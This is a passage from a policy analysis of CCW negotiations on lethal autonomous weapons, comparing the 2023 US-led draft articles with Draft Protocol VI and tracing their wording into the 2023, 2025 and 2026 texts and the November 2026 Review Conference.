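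Draft Protocol VI would require each state to make rules for registering, tracking and analysing its autonomous weapons, so that responsibility extends to their developers and manufacturers as well as to the chain of command. It also includes duties on hacking and on acquisition by terrorists, which the seven US-led articles omit.

Enforcement would depend mainly on national governments, which would have to take "all appropriate steps", including legislation, to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction or control. Every year the parties would meet and send the CCW's secretariat reports on their compliance, which it would circulate. The draft does not provide for inspections, a complaints body or penalties against a state. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines has a similar system but also requires criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill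 or seriously injure civilians in breach of it.

| | Draft articles (2023) | Draft Protocol VI (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None beyond existing IHL | Binding on states that accept it |
| Definition | Weapons that identify, select and engage targets "with lethal force" without further operator intervention | Weapons that select, target and engage "to apply force" without human intervention |
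| Test for prohibition | Incapable of lawful use under any circumstances, plus three design bans | Designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" use contrary to IHL or public conscience |
| Acts covered | Design, development and use | Development, production, possession, acquisition, deployment, transfer and use |
| Role of human control | No general standard, but controllable effects and a responsible chain of command | Meaningful human control throughout the life cycle, with the power to abort |
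| Review | States "should" carry out legal reviews during development | States must review new and modified weapons, including self-learning ones |
| Accountability | States "should" investigate incidents and act on the findings | States must register and track weapons, with responsibility extending to makers |
| Enforcement | None of its own | National laws, annual conferences and annual reports |

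The draft articles are stronger on the conduct of an attack. Draft Protocol VI does not explain how a commander should estimate civilian harm or choose precautions, and it has no procedure for investigating an attack that goes wrong.

In the example of the loitering munition at the bridge, the draft articles required the commander to consider the 10% risk of hitting a civilian vehicle, the available alternatives and the time left. Draft Protocol VI would first require the commander's government to show that an operator can watch the munition and call it off. A munition with a video link and a working abort command would probably pass if the operator has enough time to react before it dives. Without such a link, the munition very likely fails the definition of meaningful human control, and if either condition of the ban is enough on its own, the state could not even own it. If both conditions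 must hold, the ban would apply only if the munition's use also broke IHL or offended public conscience. The government would still have to retain meaningful human control, but it could argue that the 40-minute limit counts as controlled deactivation.

### The argument over a treaty in 2023

In early March 2023, days before the expert group met, the US State Department told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. It said negotiations would probably fail because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. It advised supporters of a treaty to back the six states' 2022 paper "even if they only do so as an intermediate step". The week before, 33 countries of the Americas had called for a binding instrument at a conference in Costa Rica.

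The definitions in the two drafts largely match, which suggests that the disagreement about which weapons to cover was smaller than the department made out. Even Minor, who wants a treaty, broadly accepted the US-led definition. After the May session, the ICRC reported wide support for a similar definition in the chair's draft. China's definition was further away. As Breaking Defense relays it from the US Congressional Research Service, it covers only indiscriminate, lethal systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off. China could block any text in this forum, so a negotiation there might well have failed. But that is as good a reason to negotiate elsewhere as to wait.

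The department had a stronger case about the nature of the problem. The US-led group was concerned with unlawful harm, above all to civilians, and with how commanders can avoid it. Minor opposes any targeting of people by machines because it treats human beings as objects, even when every person hit is an enemy soldier. Clarifying IHL will not settle that disagreement, so the proposed intermediate step would have left it unresolved.

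Canada's argument that guidelines do not exclude a later treaty had the same limitation. According to Stop Killer Robots' report from the March session, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 mostly developing countries, replied that non-binding principles are no substitute for clear legal rules, though Canada had not claimed that they were. The practical question was whether a treaty would ever follow the guidelines, and the record since then is not encouraging. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's members still had not settled the legal status of a future instrument in November 2026.

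Japan and the United States also argued that autonomy can improve compliance with IHL. Japan expected faster data processing to improve distinction, accuracy and the speed of targeting. Venezuela replied that IHL exists to limit human suffering and that unregulated weapons lead to violations. This doesn't really answer Japan, because a weapon that hits fewer civilians does limit suffering. A better reply is that accuracy and control are often compatible. Draft Protocol VI would allow an accurate weapon that its operators can supervise and stop, so Japan's argument counts against the protocol only where requiring supervision would rule out the more accurate weapon, for instance under heavy jamming. Such cases exist, but Japan's general claim about data processing does not show that they are common.

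Palestine argued in March that existing IHL does not codify conditions that virtually every delegation considered important, such as predictability, explainability and traceability, because those who wrote it never had to deal with autonomy. Article 1 of the draft articles partly answers this by deriving a form of predictability from distinction and proportionality, on the reasoning that nobody can apply those rules to a weapon whose effects they can't anticipate. Explainability and traceability are much harder to derive this way. States also left predictability out of the group's conclusions that May, though it should have been easy to include if it followed so plainly from existing law.

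The Palestinian delegate also asked the others to imagine not knowing which country they represented, large or small, at war or at peace, and to consider what rules they would then want. The United States answered that states should "trust the process", in which every delegation brings its own perspective. The thought experiment is a fair test of impartiality, though it might not favour a ban as clearly as Palestine assumed, because a small country facing a larger army might want cheap autonomous weapons.

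Chile and Mexico gave the most direct reply to the claim that existing law is enough. Their *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) argued that IHL still applies but is insufficient, because it was written on the assumption that humans would make the value judgements at the moment of using force. In March 2023 they added that if general rules made further regulation unnecessary, the CCW and other disarmament treaties would have no justification. The history of the CCW supports them. States adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers in 1995 even though IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and nobody now regards that protocol as redundant.

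This shows that specific rules can be worth having even where general ones apply, but not that autonomous weapons need them. A blinding laser is also much easier to identify than a weapon with too little human control. The ICRC (2025) describes the existing rules as technology-neutral and applicable to autonomous weapons, but it still urgently calls for new binding rules because the user of such a weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike (ICRC, 2026).

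Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, went further and called the case for relying on existing law circular. Governments said the law was sufficient, but also that it did not inherently prohibit autonomous weapons because it did not mention them. The two claims are consistent, since a body of law can regulate how soldiers use a weapon without banning it, but together they permit whatever the law does not address. That March, for example, Russia said it would accept a ban only on weapons that clearly could never comply with IHL, and reasoned that since highly autonomous weapons were already in service, all such weapons might be lawful in some circumstances. Article 1 of the draft articles, with its test of weapons that cannot be lawful "under any circumstances", is uncomfortably close to Russia's position.

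US officials feared that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obeyed it, and a protocol without Russia, China or the United States would leave much of the most advanced development untouched. Minor replied that clear rules would provide an international reference point even without the major military powers, and that without them the practice of those who use the weapons would set the norm. Some of the holdouts might also change their position. Minor pointed out that earlier British governments had resisted new law on other weapons but changed course once other states began negotiating.

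## What later texts took from each approach

The expert group adopted neither proposal, but both share wording with three later texts: the group's May 2023 report, the chair's December 2025 rolling text and the group's September 2026 final report. Shared wording does not prove borrowing, because both proposals drew on Additional Protocol I, earlier CCW protocols and the group's own conclusions, and so did the chairs. A phrase that appears in one proposal but not in those older sources is better evidence, but there are few such phrases.

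### The report of May 2023

The draft report that the Brazilian chair circulated on 6 May 2023 took a good deal from both approaches. Under it, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts would have addressed weapons that, "once activated, are able to identify, select, track, and apply force to targets". The US-led definition also includes "identify" and a reference to activation, while "apply force" is the wording of Draft Protocol VI. The draft report restated the main condition of Article 1 as a prohibition on using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires. The people responsible for a weapon would also have had to be able, "where feasible", to interrupt or disable it, a requirement found in Draft Protocol VI but not in the draft articles.

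None of these provisions appears in the report that the group adopted on 19 May, GGE on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023, French version). The report does not define the weapons and says only that any characterisation of them should allow for future changes in the technology. Under the report, states must not use the weapons if they cannot do so in compliance with IHL, and they need to retain control over them to respect international law. Where necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, geographical reach and scale of the operation, and should train and instruct operators. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) highlights the duty to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle.

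Little of this can be credited to either side. The rule on weapons incapable of lawful use came from the group's earlier conclusions and is close to a tautology. The list of limits closely resembles the one in Article 1, but the ICRC had recommended limits on targets, duration, geographical scope and scale in 2021, before the United States and its partners published anything similar. The sentence on control is closer to Draft Protocol VI than to the draft articles, which set no general standard of control. However, it omits the words "meaningful" and "human" and doesn't specify who must have control or how much.

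The chair had also wanted the group to develop "a single set of measures" next, but the adopted report left the group's future work to the CCW's annual meeting that November. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), states at that meeting told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty and supporters of guidelines could both accept this wording.

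### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS spent 2024 and 2025 revising the rolling text under its new Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In the version of 18 December 2025, the group recorded provisional consensus on the wording, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

| | Draft articles (2023) | Draft Protocol VI (2022) | GGE report (May 2023) | Rolling text (December 2025) |
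|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" | Select, target and engage "to apply force without human intervention" | None | "identify, select, and engage a target", whether or not anyone dies |
| Weapons incapable of lawful use | No use, design or development | A wide ban, but only with a lack of meaningful human control if "and" is read literally | No use | No use, manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer |
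| Effects | "capable of being anticipated and controlled" | Operators must be able to supervise and abort | No separate rule | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" |
| Limits on target, time and area | Developers "should" consider them | No limits on time or area | States should set them where necessary | States "should" set them, along with the number of engagements |
| Human control | No general standard | "Meaningful human control" | Control is needed | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

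The definition combines the verbs of the draft articles, "select and engage", with the scope of Draft Protocol VI. It drops "with lethal force", and a separate paragraph confirms that a system used only to injure people or destroy objects still counts. These changes resolve the main criticism of the US-led wording. The verbs can't be credited to the draft articles alone, because the Pentagon had used them for years.

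The strongest sign of US-led influence is the rolling text's language on effects. It prohibits using a weapon if the effects of its attacks "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent that IHL requires in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the weapon's effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol", but that rule has no equivalent of "anticipated", which the draft articles paired with control in 2023. A later paragraph of the rolling text keeps that pairing. It says states should ensure that effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled", including by limiting targets, duration, area and number of engagements. Article 1 used such limits for the same purpose but called only for developers to consider them, whereas the rolling text recommends applying them.

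The drafters accepted Draft Protocol VI's idea of human control but replaced the word "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". Under their text, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The draft articles contain no such sentence, although the British government had long used "context-appropriate" for its own policy. The phrase probably gives military planners more room than "meaningful" would, since a state could argue that a ship's missile defence needs very little human input once switched on. Campaigners noticed the change, and one side event at the September 2026 session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title (UNODA, 2026).

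The control provisions are also less strict in their details than those in Draft Protocol VI. States should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism such as self-destruction or self-deactivation. The loitering munition at the bridge, which disarms itself after 40 minutes, would meet that measure even if nobody could call it back. Draft Protocol VI would very likely have required an abort command. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines lists similar mechanisms, so their inclusion here does not show borrowing from Article 1, which also covered self-destruct features. Another measure would keep a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters through real-time machine learning. Draft Protocol VI addressed the same danger by requiring a new review after a weapon had learned.

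Under one measure, states should restrict the use of these weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, this goes further than either proposal because it would exclude attacks on soldiers, which many supporters of a treaty wanted to ban but neither proposal prohibited. The phrase may just be loose drafting for "military objectives", since the stated aim is to reduce harm to civilians.

Draft Protocol VI had a clearer influence on which acts states would give up. The rolling text would have them refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, whereas the draft articles covered only design, development and use. The new provision has a narrow exception for training and countermeasures that resembles exceptions in the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so the provision may be based on them. The duty to take "all appropriate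 steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under a state's jurisdiction appears almost word for word in both Draft Protocol VI and the 1996 mines protocol, so it may have come from either.

The rolling text's provisions on accountability come closer to Article 6 of the draft articles. Much like Article 6, they recommend that States provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. But they turn two of Article 6's "should" recommendations into obligations. States "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents.

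The rolling text omits much of the most original material in the draft articles. Article 2 set out when a combatant may rely on a machine, Article 4 listed the information a commander needs for a proportionality judgment, and Article 5 presented autonomy as a possible precaution. The rolling text covers distinction, proportionality and precautions in one sentence requiring compliance with them. A commander at the bridge would learn from the text to limit where and when the munition operates, but not how to weigh a 10% risk of striking a civilian vehicle. The text also omits Draft Protocol VI's provisions for registering and tracking weapons, annual meetings and compliance reports, though some of these could hardly appear in a text whose legal nature was still undecided.

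### The final report of September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the final afternoon the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text, and a United Nations transcript (2026) confirms that the group adopted it by consensus.

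States would not accept the definition in paragraph 25 without an interpretation. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph. The definition therefore depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for, and the group had declined proposals based on purpose or primary function. The draft articles also define a weapon by its capabilities. Under this approach, a state can't exempt a weapon by describing its autonomous mode as secondary.

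The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets" that people choose from a category within which the machine chooses. This implies that a weapon directed only at a particular enemy formation identified by an officer might fall outside the definition. The munition at the bridge probably falls within it, because the commander expects a particular column but the munition searches for anything it classifies as armoured and could strike a tractor. Nigeria, a sponsor of Draft Protocol VI, supported the paragraph and the addition of "specific", and called the characterisation functional and technologically neutral in another United Nations transcript.

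Human Rights Watch reports that the final text still requires human control and judgment and still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. It also lists what was removed, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. During the session, two diplomatic sources had told Le Poidevin of Reuters that the two countries proposed late changes and deletions. Neither account attributes each deletion to a particular government, so comparing the deletions with the 2023 draft articles can show only whether the United States would have had to depart from its own proposal to seek them.

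Some of the deletions are hard to reconcile with the 2023 draft articles. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words is in the December 2025 version, so they must have entered a later draft. In 2023 the United States and its partners had written that a weapon "needs to perform with adequate reliability", and they required that it be possible to anticipate its effects, which is a form of predictability. They wrote nothing about traceability, and the closest they came to explainability was understandable controls. The group also removed references to design and development, which is the hardest deletion to reconcile with the draft articles because all of Article 1 is about them.

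Other changes fit the 2023 paper well. The final report drops ethical considerations, which the draft articles had already left out, although the six states' 2022 paper had called for ethics reviews. It also refers only to IHL, the sole basis of the draft articles, where earlier versions covered all international law. The two governments reportedly also wanted to remove human review of targets. The draft articles required commanders to intend to strike military objectives and to assess expected harm, but did not require a person to approve each target the machine found. The December text had come closer to requiring such approval by calling for a human assessment of legal obligations, in particular for the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.

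In March 2026 Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the United States and Russia opposed new binding instruments on the ground that existing law is enough, which was an old US argument. This doesn't explain why the United States would want to delete the reference to reliability, if it was in fact behind the deletion. It may have been able to accept the reference in a paper whose Article 7 ruled out new obligations, but not in a text that most participants hoped to turn into a treaty.

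Türkiye's statement that afternoon supports this reading, though it was speaking only for itself. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements did not create new legal obligations or alter existing ones, which is very close to Article 7. It also said that every "must" reflected only obligations a state already had. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, named the paragraph on legal reviews as one of those with a "must". Both the draft articles and the December rolling text had recommended such reviews with "should", whereas Draft Protocol VI made them compulsory. The wording on reviews had apparently moved towards the treaty camp's position, and Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that it added no new obligation.

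### The sponsors after 2023

All eleven sponsors resubmitted the Draft Articles in 2025, but in May of that year ten of them joined a statement without the United States. Nobody resubmitted the paper in 2026. UNODA lists five working papers for that year, from Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC, the chair and the Human Flag Association.

But states that issued statements without the United States did not necessarily join the campaign to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" for fulfilling the group's mandate and said they were ready to negotiate from it. According to Automated Decision Research, these countries submitted the statement again that November. The November paper names twelve of the fourteen sponsors of the 2023 Protocol VI paper but none of the eleven sponsors of the draft articles. Those twelve had evidently accepted,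 as a starting point, a text without "meaningful human control" or most of the mechanisms they had proposed, which was a considerable concession on substance for the sake of a negotiation.

Support for negotiating grew quickly over the following year. By the end of the September 2026 session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour. Of these, 70 were CCW members, about 55% of the membership, which would have been enough to win a vote in most other bodies.

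A vote in the UN General Assembly's First Committee on 29 October 2026 isolated the United States further. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries supported a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, so none of the ten other sponsors of the draft articles opposed it. Because the resolution did not specify a binding instrument, governments that preferred guidelines could still vote for it.

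### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members had to choose the group's next mandate at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, released a slower version, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

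Either mandate would have committed states to the legal form that Draft Protocol VI had advocated since 2022, though not to its content. The competing language at the conference was about clarifying or codifying existing law, the purpose stated in Article 7 of the draft articles. Codifying can produce a binding treaty, as it did with much of the law of war, but a mandate confined to existing law would have excluded any new limit, such as requiring that operators be able to recall a weapon. Løvold had reported in October that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The State Department declined to comment on Schialer's text.

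By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would be about three quarters of the CCW's membership if all of them belonged to it, but the CCW still required consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections and that the effort to obtain a treaty mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blamed the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since one objection was enough to block consensus and the United States had no need to object loudly while Russia was doing so.

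The conference then agreed that, by 2028, states would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the compromise as two years in which countries can suggest rules that may be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots had warned that a mandate without a specified outcome would be a "meaningless waste of resources".

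The campaign's judgement seems too harsh given how the group's mandate has changed. The group was to elaborate "possible measures" for 2023 and formulate "elements of an instrument" from 2024 to 2026, and it now has to produce the instrument. But the change does little to settle the dispute between the two sets of sponsors. A protocol or a non-binding text like the draft articles would fulfil the new mandate, and Russia or the United States could still block either.
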